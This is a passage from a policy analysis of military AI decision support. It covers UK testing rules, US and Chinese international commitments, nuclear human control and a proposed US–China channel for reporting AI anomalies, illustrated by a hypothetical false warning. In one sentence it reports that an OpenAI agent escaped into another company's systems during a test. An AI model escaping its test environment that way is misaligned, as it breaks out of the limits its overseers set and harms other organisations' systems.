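Britain specifies in more detail what testers must show and who is accountable for it. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), explicitly covers decision-support tools, including software that develops courses of action or plans logistics. It exempts common office software when the material produced with it poses low risk.

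Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. That part's board must send the ministry's second most senior civil servant an annual statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The level of approval rises with the ethical risk that remains after safeguards. Each part can approve minor and moderate risks itself, but a defence-wide body must approve major ones. Severe or critical risks go to the same senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

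The directive also covers most of what the tests have to measure. Developers must keep separate data for training, testing and final verification, and reserve the verification data for a separate team. Projects must analyze how an enemy might interfere with the AI or its data, and tell whoever owns the risk about any remaining weakness. After an update, they must test both old and new behavior. They must involve users in testing, including after a model has been retrained, and training should help those users "calibrate their trust" under different conditions. The ministry must not adopt a system if the problems of assuring it present too much risk.

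In British directives, "must" means compulsory and "should" means recommended, and the provisions that most directly affect the commander tend to use "should". When AI gives advice to an operator, the project *should* identify other sources of the same information. When AI supports an important or risky decision, an expert *should* carry out additional checks on its output. In the coast road case, following these two provisions would mean that someone looks at the drone video, but a headquarters could skip both without breaking the directive.

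In its cover note, the UK Ministry of Defence called the directive an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A year later, its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described implementation as at a "formative stage". All 17 listed organizations had nominated a responsible officer, but in their statements the officers identified a shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem. The officers make sure that other people have a process for testing or certifying systems, but that process is worth little without qualified people to run it.

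CSIS adds that the duty to monitor AI at "an appropriate rate" has not yet been translated into concrete contract terms, even though a system that tested well can fail six months into use. Britain is also under pressure to move quickly. In the June 2026 letter *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, UK Ministry of Defence leaders wrote to all defence personnel about the importance of adopting AI faster than adversaries.

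NATO's published principles include reliability and responsibility but leave each member to decide who tests what. The British directive reported in 2024 that the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. A common certificate would solve a practical problem for British forces, whose responsible officer must be satisfied that a foreign AI system meets British policy before they use it. If the system is American and its model changes within 30 days of each public release, that officer may have to reassess it every few weeks or rely on American tests.

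### What is known about Chinese testing

The PLA publishes nothing like the US test office's annual report or JSP 936, so it is unclear what a Chinese tool must do before a commander may rely on it. The weaknesses that Chinese authors described between 2020 and 2022 would affect testing as much as training. If exercises lack the scale of combat, a good score in an exercise is weak evidence of how a tool would perform in war. If nobody can establish which vehicles in a battle were launchers, testers have no correct answers to score the software against.

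In their review for RAND, Wang and colleagues found a framework for rating the vulnerability of PLA systems. This is the best evidence of newer work, and it suggests that PLA researchers are thinking about how models perform under attack. However, a published framework doesn't show that any unit has used it, or that a system with a bad rating would be kept out of service. Procurement records could in principle provide more evidence, since a buyer has to decide what counts as acceptable work, but the records from 2023 and 2024 don't include the results of acceptance tests.

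False reporting could also make the tests unreliable, because officers who would invent training results have the same reasons to invent good results for software their superiors want. Testers from outside the unit would help, provided their careers didn't depend on the result.

The PLA may test its systems thoroughly in secret. The United States also classifies detailed test results. The main difference is that outsiders can read the US and British rules and the audits that criticize them. Those audits make the US system look worse than a system whose failures nobody publishes.

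### Venezuela and Iran

The US operations of 2026 tested AI tools in another way, by using them to support real attacks. In June, NOTUS reported that the Pentagon had pushed to deploy AI-powered systems in large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran. The article doesn't describe what AI did in Venezuela, so that operation provides no evidence about whether the AI's advice was good. Even a successful mission wouldn't show that the advice was good, since the staff might have succeeded by ignoring it.

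More is known about Iran. Claude reportedly helped with the first day's 1,000 attacks, but NOTUS doesn't report that Claude or any other model selected the girls' school that was struck by mistake. It traces the school's "military facility" label to data that were reportedly out of date.

If that is right, the known error was in the record, and the people responsible for keeping the record current either made the error or failed to correct it. An AI tool may have passed on the old label, ranked the school above other targets or missed newer images that showed children, but the report documents none of these. It also doesn't establish that officers approved the strike too quickly. A thousand attacks in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people work on different targets at the same time, so this doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

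A test of the model alone could have missed the error. If testers had checked the model's answers against the same outdated database, they would have marked "military facility" as correct. To catch the error, they would have needed an independent, more recent source, such as new imagery.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command, rather than the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. This identifies who is accountable for the strike, but to find out what went wrong, an investigator would need to know which version of each tool the staff used, when someone last updated the school's record, what the screen showed, and which images the approving officer opened.

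## What the governments have put in international texts

The US and British rules on testing and human judgment bind only the forces that issued them. Governments have also written texts for each other on what every country should do about military AI, but none is legally binding. China's texts come mostly from its foreign ministry, so they show what Beijing will endorse abroad but not what a PLA officer must do with a machine's advice.

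### China's papers on military AI

China's main text is its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which China submitted under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. The paper calls on countries to keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control and to try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It also calls on them to improve AI's reliability, train operators, avoid the premature use of technologies that could do serious harm, and treat humans as "the final subject of responsibility". PLA Daily makes the same point about responsibility when it argues for human commanders.

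In the coast-road example, the demand for human control covers the missiles but not the headquarters software that picks their targets, because that software isn't a weapon. A commander could therefore meet the demand while approving every target unread. The clauses on reliability and responsibility are broader, but the paper sets no standard of reliability and doesn't mention over-reliance.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 covers both civilian and military AI. It calls for AI that people can control, explain and predict, but on military use it mainly asks countries, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible. China's submission to the UN, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), adds a proposal for testing and assessment based on levels of risk. It doesn't specify which level a tool that ranks targets would fall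 into, or who would decide.

In the Chinese edition of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, Qi Haotian of Peking University also cites China's latest arms control white paper. He cites its view that AI, outer space and cyberspace are new frontiers of global governance, where the major powers should help to write widely accepted rules. This view concerns who writes the rules more than how a commander should treat advice from AI.

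The 2025 submission doesn't mention over-reliance either, although PLA Daily had warned five years earlier that human supervision could weaken. China's diplomats may have left it out because they were writing about how states should treat each other. Much of both papers is about arms races, hegemony and the pursuit of "absolute military advantage". Over-reliance is a weakness inside a country's own military headquarters, and a government has little reason to publicize it.

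### The Political Declaration

The United States unveiled its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. Steene and Jenks (2023) go through its ten measures in a commentary of the same name. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the declaration. According to the commentary, the term "military AI capabilities" includes decision-support systems and even payroll software.

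The declaration mentions automation bias, which the Chinese papers don't. It says states should train the people who use AI, and those who approve its use, to understand its limits well enough to make informed judgments and reduce the risk of that bias. This covers commanders as well as analysts. Steene and Jenks expect this understanding to reduce over-reliance, although Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a little knowledge may not be enough.

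States should also give each system well-defined uses, test it rigorously within those uses throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it goes wrong. These measures would help a headquarters too, but it would be hard to give a general-purpose "battle buddy" well-defined uses.

The declaration calls for accountability through the use of AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". This wording leaves room for autonomous weapons because it doesn't explicitly require human control of weapons.

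| Provision | Chinese papers (2021, 2025) | Political Declaration (November 2023) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Humans are the final subject of responsibility | Accountable use within a human chain of command | Match |
| Human control | Required for "relevant weapon systems" | No explicit requirement | Differ |
| Stopping a system | People should be able to suspend weapons at any time | States should be able to disengage or deactivate any military AI | Similar, but the declaration is broader |
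| Reliability and testing | Improve reliability; test according to risk | Test rigorously within defined uses, throughout the system's life | Similar aim, more detail in the declaration |
| Training | Necessary training for operators | Training for users and approvers in what the system can and can't do | Similar, but the declaration is broader |
| Over-reliance | Silent | Reduce automation bias through training | China silent |
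| Senior oversight and auditing | No specific provision | Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses; defence staff can audit development | China silent |
| Seeking absolute military advantage | Countries should refrain | Silent | US-led text silent |
| AI in nuclear decisions | Silent | Silent | Both silent |

Even where the provisions match, a rival would have trouble checking compliance. Steene and Jenks explain that the auditing measure gives a country's own defence personnel access to its methods and data but doesn't require access for outsiders. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate.

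### Whether Washington still stands by the declaration

Support for the declaration grew quickly at first. Vice President Harris announced 32 endorsing states on November 1, 2023. Later that month, Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post reported 45, not including China. By March 2024, there were 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). At the inaugural plenary meeting, the endorsing states planned three working groups, with the United States as one of the chairs.

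The number of endorsing countries then nearly stopped growing. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by two analysts at the Center for a New American Security, counts 54 countries besides the United States that had endorsed the declaration as of May 2026, a net gain of at most one in two years. The analysts treat the declaration as still in force but suggest that Trump and Xi "could refresh these principles".

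The Trump administration doesn't appear to have withdrawn from the declaration. But in the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered at the UN that October, it claimed to set the "global gold standard" for responsible military use of AI without mentioning the declaration. It also said that AI would reduce accidental harm by improving commanders' situational awareness, but didn't mention over-reliance.

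The declaration is probably still formally US policy but no longer a priority. The US government could settle the question by reaffirming the declaration or publishing what it has done to carry out the measure on automation bias.

### The Lima statement and nuclear advice

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS says the statement took a year of "grinding diplomacy". The two governments announced it in their accounts of the meeting, but did not define human control or agree on a way to verify it.

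People have since described the commitment in different ways. CNAS refers to humans making the "final decision" on nuclear use. Sun Chenghao, in the Tsinghua collection, describes a consensus that nuclear weapons will always be under human control. His version is broader, because control of a weapon could also include how a force stores, targets and launches it.

At a minimum, the statement rules out a machine that orders a nuclear strike by itself. It doesn't cover conventional weapons, or the software that assesses whether an attack is under way and lists a leader's options. An AI system could mistake a rocket test for an attack, and a second one could draft three responses that don't include waiting. A president who picked one of the three would still have controlled the decision, as the statement requires.

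Much can depend on the assessment that comes before a launch decision. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five US missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. He had no authority to launch anything, so a state could give his job to an AI system and still comply with the Lima statement.

Chinese scholars see this gap. Qi writes that AI enters the process at many points where people and machines work together, so "controlling the button" isn't the hardest problem. He warns that the risk of strategic misjudgment will rise sharply if leaders rely too much on recommendations from biased or opaque software. Jingdong Yuan (2026) reviews Chinese writing in *China and AI-Military Integration* and adds that AI could leave leaders less time and give them inaccurate assessments. Each side would also struggle to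 predict what the other's AI might recommend.

The two presidents could agree on human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons partly because neither country had to give up anything useful. A ban on AI advice would be much harder to agree on, since both militaries want better early warning. Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic and says AI may have benefits there.

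Some national commitments go further. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers advice, but an officer who forwards an AI assessment without checking it would arguably still count as involved. Das (2023) reported in *Modern Warfare* that the first version of the Political Declaration also covered nuclear weapons. The November version has no nuclear paragraph.

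China has long pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, which should give its leaders less reason to act on an early warning. The pledge wouldn't protect them from a false report that a nuclear attack had already landed, because they would then see a launch as retaliation.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a broader resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, and so covers more than the decision to launch. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it, but China did not.

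The three Western powers voted against something close to their own pledge. They may have objected to other parts of the text, such as its statement that only eliminating nuclear weapons can guarantee that they will not be used. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) finds that rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit what the resolution can achieve.

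### Who endorsed the summit texts and UN resolutions

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's "call to action" in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. Neither country signed the declaration from the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

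| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Led | Did not endorse |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Against | Neither against nor abstaining |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Not against |
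| REAIM declaration, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that 85 countries attended the summit in A Coruña and 35 signed the declaration. In its account of the summit, the Chinese delegation repeated the main points of China's earlier papers and called for a larger UN role. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, gave a more detailed explanation, writing that China doubted vague phrases such as "responsible use", feared that the rules would entrench Western dominance, and needed room to develop its own military AI while it was catching up. These reasons are plausible but not official. Analysts quoted by Wang in 2023 similarly thought that China preferred multilateral discussions to agreeing to limit its military options.

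Jin also thought Washington wanted to protect its technological lead and keep its freedom of action. In Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

The US government supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed the next one in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* quotes the US delegation's objection that the 2025 text could lead to "centralised control over a critical technology" and over American warfighters.

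That resolution did little more than arrange a three-day meeting. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi voting against. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the meeting took place in Geneva in June 2026 and was the first of its kind under UN auspices. The United States therefore seems to have objected more to where the talks might lead than to what the resolution required.

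China gives up little by supporting talks, though its record looks more cooperative. It abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution, which asked states to finish drafting parts of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". Those negotiations could eventually restrict weapons that China wants to build.

Decision support has also received less attention than weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026) that 31 states sent the UN secretary-general their views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Many of the contributions treated AI that supports decisions on the use of force as especially risky. Most governments may not have worked out a position on decision support yet.

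### "Control", "reliability" and "autonomy" in two languages

Even identical commitments could mean different things in Chinese and English. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019. Each institution has published three reports on AI terminology to help the two sides understand each other. The Chinese and English editions of the Tsinghua essays contain several examples of such differences in meaning.

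*Control* is the most important term. Qi describes China's position as keeping military AI "safe, reliable, controllable, and under human control". In Chinese, *kekong* (controllable) describes a property of the system, while *renlei kongzhi* (human control) describes what people do with it. *Kekong* is close to what US Memorandum 11 calls "controllability", and a headquarters can have a controllable system even if nobody there questions the day's target list. Chinese papers call for human control of weapons, while Directive 3000.09 calls for human judgment. An officer who can stop a system has control over it, but he exercises judgment only if he thinks about whether to stop it.

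States in the CCW talks have tried to combine control and judgment in the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Bruun and colleagues report that most states endorsed it in 2025. The United States accepted control and judgment as useful guidance for complying with the law of war, but not as existing legal requirements.

*Reliability* is hard to interpret mainly because of the words used with it. *Kekao*, the usual Chinese word for "reliable", appears in official phrases beside *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". The English version of China's 2025 submission calls for "secure, reliable, and controllable" AI in one place and for "safety, reliability, and controllability" in another. An American tester would test separately for safety, which concerns accidents, and security, which concerns attacks. *Kekao* can also describe people, and the PLA uses it for politically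 dependable troops. Neither the Chinese papers nor the Political Declaration gives a figure or a test for reliability, so two governments could both promise "reliable" AI and mean very different error rates.

China and the United States define *autonomy* differently. In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, China defined the autonomy of the weapons it was concerned about as the absence of human intervention and control during the entire task. A missile that chooses its own target but lets an operator call it back is autonomous under the US directive but might not be under China's definition. The Chinese word, *zizhu*, also means national self-reliance, so a Chinese text that defends "autonomous" AI development may be about developing AI without American chips.

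## Whether shared doubts could support confidence-building measures

Two governments that mean different things by "reliable" AI can still warn each other when a system goes wrong. Such a warning is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of rivals misreading each other. Older examples include hotlines and advance notice of military exercises. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but it isn't publicly clear who will answer it or whether it will cover military systems.

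### The official talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats led the talks, and China's published list of participating agencies included neither country's defence ministry. US officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials about US technology restrictions. The next round took place more than two years later.

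Trump and Xi agreed to open a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collects specialists' views on the "uncertain promise" of the channels the two leaders announced. Just before the September round, Xiao (2026) noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Beijing had not published an agenda for the dialogue, so Washington was proposing many of the topics.

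A few days before the September round, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was open to discussing shared risks, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*. The two teams then discussed AI during their trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, and CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that Bessent judged the whole meeting "very successful". It isn't clear whether either military sent anyone.

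Xi's state visit to Washington followed on September 23–25. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the AI dialogue and the incident channel together as one of the eight results. It adds that, separately from the eight, the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the AI talks are meant to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That seems to refer more to criminals and terrorists than to a headquarters that trusts a bad forecast.

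In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, according to the same report.

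Officers from the two militaries had met a week before the speech, but neither side's summary of the meeting mentions AI. According to the Pentagon's summary in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), their working group discussed additional channels and quicker ways to communicate. The aim was to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to the Chinese defence ministry's version in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

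| Date | Meeting | Was AI discussed? | Did the armed forces take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AI talks in Geneva | Yes | China listed no defence agency |
| September 2026 | AI talks during trade consultations | Yes | Not publicly known |
| November 2–3, 2026 | Military crisis-communication working group | Not mentioned in either summary | Yes |
| November 19, 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Yes, according to Bessent | Not publicly known |

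The officials who discuss AI and the officers who discuss military crises appear to have been meeting separately. The governments planned another AI exchange for November, but it isn't clear whether it took place.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of the agreement from one interview. Bessent first described human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The last version is much narrower than the others, because it would allow software to pick every target once a person had launched the operation. Udinmwen's *Trump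 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Even the narrow version goes beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the understanding as Bessent described it doesn't cover the advice a commander receives.

### Qi's channel for anomalies

The most detailed proposal for such advice comes from Qi Haotian of Peking University, in the Tsinghua essays by Xiao and colleagues. He wants China and the United States to tell each other promptly when an AI-related accident or anomaly occurs. An anomaly could be a warning system reporting launches that no other sensor detects, or a drone leaving its planned route.

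Qi argues that the channel's operators should only try to find out whether a dangerous anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", and should not try to solve the crisis or settle blame while it is going on. These possibilities call for different reactions. If a system is degraded, a rival may see odd behavior for a few hours and can wait for it to end. If someone is spoofing the system by feeding it false signals, a third party may be trying to start a fight. If the fault is spreading, the rival should check its own systems.

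Qi also proposes a short template so that officials don't have to write a diplomatic note from scratch at short notice. It would contain the time window, the affected sector, the sender's initial confidence about who or what caused the anomaly, signs of spoofing, and the steps taken to contain the anomaly. The sender would not have to describe the model or how it works.

His fellow contributors want to use existing agreements. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua would ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the nuclear statement, and would apply the same principle to other strategic systems that could have a large deterrent effect. He admits that scholars and retired officers would first have to work out which systems to include. He would also build on the statement by breaking nuclear operations into steps and looking for the risks of AI in each one. This could cover advice from AI, since assessing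 a warning is one of the steps. But on military matters generally, Sun advises governments to build on principles they already share and not to rush into substantive military talks.

Dong Ting, also at Tsinghua, proposes adding a procedure to the existing crisis channels for incidents involving AI-generated content. It would give the two governments a few hours to consult and verify before either responded politically. Her proposal concerns fake videos, but these could also mislead an intelligence staff that feeds online video into its software.

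US proposals have drawn more on rules for military encounters. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It could, for example, set out how a drone should behave near another country's ship. Such rules suit machines that move, because the other crew can see what they do, but would be much harder to apply to decision-support software that advises a general.

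The militaries' own working group could discuss decision support without any new institution. Officers could explain what each side would do if its warning software failed, and whom the other side should call. They could also compare how they teach people to doubt a machine, which would be one way to hold the exchange on human judgment that Bessent described. PLA Daily and the British defence ministry already publish some of this advice, so the two sides could begin with material that isn't secret. The main limit is that a rival wants to know how officers act when they are tired, which a syllabus doesn't show.

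### A false warning before dawn

A hypothetical crisis shows how Qi's channel might work. During a tense week in the Taiwan Strait, a US headquarters is watching a coast road in eastern China. At 3:10 a.m., its software reports that 12 missile launchers will be ready to fire by 5:00. The vehicles are actually three launchers on a routine exercise and six fuel tankers. A recent update has made the software count each launcher twice and label the tankers as launchers.

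The US commander believes the report. He orders his ships out of harbour and disperses his aircraft so that missiles can't destroy them on the ground. Chinese software detects the movements and warns that the United States is preparing to attack. A Chinese commander puts real launchers on alert, which the US software can now report accurately. After an hour, each headquarters has good evidence that the other is getting ready to fight, although neither government meant to.

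Suppose an analyst looks at the drone video at 3:30, sees fuel hoses and persuades the commander that something is wrong. With Qi's template, the US message might look like this.

| Part of the message | What the headquarters could send |
|---|---|
| Time window | Some warnings since 2:40 may be false |
| Affected sector | Surveillance of one stretch of coast |
| Confidence in attribution | Low, but a software fault seems more likely than interference |
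| Signs of spoofing | None found so far |
| Containment | The software is disconnected, and ships have stopped leaving harbour |

The last line is probably the most valuable, because the Chinese headquarters can check part of it on its own radar. It also gives the Chinese commander an innocent explanation for what he has been watching. He may not believe it yet, but he can delay putting more launchers on alert while he checks.

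The timing is tight. If approval from Washington takes 25 minutes and translating and sending the message takes ten, it arrives at 4:05. The Chinese side might need another 30 minutes to find out what is on the road and reply, which leaves the US commander 25 minutes before the supposed deadline. If the duty officer in Beijing first has to spend half an hour finding someone authorized to answer, the reply comes five minutes too late. If a missile were already reported in flight, there would be no time for this exchange.

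A more basic limit is that nobody will report an anomaly unless someone first doubts the machine. If the analyst had not looked at the video, or the commander had overruled her, he would have mistaken the software fault for a Chinese attack. Automation bias would then have left the channel unused when it was needed. This is a reason to let either side ask questions as well as report faults. The Chinese headquarters could ask at 3:40 why the ships were leaving, which might prompt the Americans to look at the road again.

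The channel also can't reveal what an enemy intends, so at best it removes one false reason for fighting. If the launchers were real and the crews had orders to fire, an accurate message about a software fault elsewhere would not stop them.

### Who would answer

Companies and universities hold most of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments hold the authority to manage crises. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap". If a faulty software update caused a crisis, the person able to explain the fault would probably be an engineer at the company that wrote the update, but the senior official able to tell Beijing about it would never have seen the software. Xiao suggests starting with AI emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into something more formal.

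Choosing which agencies should take part will be awkward. A Treasury-led dialogue suits incidents like the one Xiao describes, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into another company's systems during a test and a Chinese model helped to contain it, because companies and civilian officials would handle such a case. A false warning at a military headquarters would need the military channel, whose operators might see a software fault as outside their responsibility.

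The planned memorandum between the militaries would be a natural place for Qi's template. But by mid-November, talks were moving slowly because of disagreements within the US administration, according to the Russian magazine Profile, which cited the South China Morning Post. A search in early December found no report that the two sides had signed it. Meanwhile, the AI channel's operators and the military could at least have each other's numbers.

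### Why a rival might stay silent

A military gains when its enemy trusts an unreliable AI system. The PLA practises deceiving an opponent's AI, so it has reason to hope that US officers will believe what theirs tells them. Helping those officers calibrate their trust would undermine that work. The United States has the same incentive towards China. Qi concedes that recognising common risks is not enough to stop suspicion from reinforcing itself.

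Whether a country welcomes an enemy's error depends on the kind of error, though. China would benefit in a war if US software missed its camouflaged launchers, but it could be attacked if the software reported an attack that wasn't happening. So the two countries have a common interest in preventing false alarms before a war, even if each would like the other to miss things once it starts. This is a much stronger argument for a channel like Qi's, which is for clearing up alarms, than for general help with each other's AI. The argument weakens as war gets closer, because a side that has decided to fight may want to keep its enemy confused.

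Admitting a fault reveals information to a rival, even if the message follows a short template. For example, if China was jamming a stretch of coast at 2:40, a US message reporting false warnings since 2:40 would confirm that the jamming worked. Mentioning signs of spoofing would show which deception the US had noticed. A rival could also count a year's messages to estimate how often the software fails.

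The sender can make a report less damaging to itself by leaving lines blank or waiting until the danger has passed to add details. In the invented crisis, the Chinese side has already seen the ships leave, so silence wouldn't hide the software's effect on the fleet and would only leave the Chinese side to guess the reason. A government should therefore find it easier to report faults with visible effects, which are also the ones most likely to alarm a rival. It would have little reason to report a bad recommendation that its staff caught in time.

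A PLA officer who exaggerates his unit's readiness because he fears his superiors is also unlikely to tell them that new software has failed, and they can't tell Washington about failures they don't know about. A rule protecting officers who report faults quickly would help more than a better hotline. US officers also worry about their careers, but auditors and journalists make serious failures harder to hide for long.

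### Whether to believe the message

A government planning a surprise attack would have reason to blame its preparations on a computer fault. The Chinese headquarters in the example has to consider this, and some arithmetic shows what would persuade it.

Suppose the Chinese staff think there is a 30% chance that the United States is about to attack. A US government with no plan to attack would send a reassuring message 95% of the time, and one planning to attack would send it 90% of the time, because lying is easy. Receiving the message should lower the staff's estimate only to 29%, since 0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.29.

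Suppose instead that the United States promises to have its ships back in harbour by 4:30. An innocent government makes and keeps the promise 80% of the time. An attacker does so only 10% of the time, because returning would expose the ships. If the Chinese staff see the ships return, their estimate of the chance of an attack falls from 30% to about 5%, since 0.3 × 0.1 ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.05. But if the United States makes the promise and the ships are innocently delayed, the delay could look like proof of a lie, so a government should promise only what it can do quickly.

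These figures are invented, and an attacker who planned to use only missiles could send the ships home without giving up much. Still, the calculation suggests changing Qi's template so that the containment line names, where possible, something the other side can see for itself.

The US–Soviet hotline worked even though the two governments didn't trust each other when they agreed to set it up in June 1963. Eight months earlier, Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko had assured President Kennedy that Soviet aid to Cuba was defensive, while Soviet crews were installing nuclear missiles there. During the crisis that followed, diplomatic cables took hours, and one message from Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode, according to Dong's essay in the collection by Xiao and colleagues.

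Washington and Moscow first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. On June 8, Israeli forces attacked the US intelligence ship *Liberty* by mistake, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. Moscow could have taken them for an intervention in the war, so President Johnson used the hotline to explain where they were going and why. This is close to what Qi proposes, because the message was about one event and explained a movement the other side might see, and Soviet ships nearby could watch what the aircraft did next.

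Dong adds that the two governments used the link again in 1971 and 1973, and that it resolved no fundamental dispute but sometimes gave the leaders a few more hours. But two days after the *Liberty* message, Premier Alexei Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting. A channel meant for clarification can also carry threats, which is a reason to give it a fixed template and keep it separate from the leaders' own line.

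The hotline evidence also comes from only a few crises, and nobody can know how they would have gone without the hotline. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that enemies can use such a link honestly when it suits them.

### Rules at sea

The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 offers another kind of precedent. Warships of the two navies had been shadowing each other at close range and sometimes colliding. The agreement barred crews from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and gave them signals for explaining their manoeuvres. Officers from the two navies met each year to review complaints. Sean Lynn-Jones concluded in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that the agreement had made serious incidents less common.

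The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement was easier to accept because it did not limit weapons or close any waters. Naval officers ran it largely out of public view, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. An annual review of AI-related false alarms could work the same way. Officers might find a year-old case far less embarrassing to discuss than one from last week.

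The comparison fails in one important respect. A captain knows when somebody has aimed a gun at him and can support a complaint with photographs, but a Chinese commander can't see whether a US headquarters followed its software blindly, checked it or switched it off. The review would have to rely on what each side chose to disclose about its decisions. It could deal reliably only with their visible results, such as ships leaving harbour at night.

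China and the United States already have rules of this kind. They set up regular talks on maritime safety in 1998 and agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015. Even so, the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of US aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The US and Soviet navies both wanted to operate near each other safely during the Cold War, whereas China would prefer that US forces did not come so close.

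### Phones that nobody answered

The record of US–China military communication is much worse than the hotline's. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US surveillance aircraft near Hainan island, and Chinese officials did not take the US ambassador's calls for hours. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's top official for Asia, said in 2021 that when the United States had used its hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

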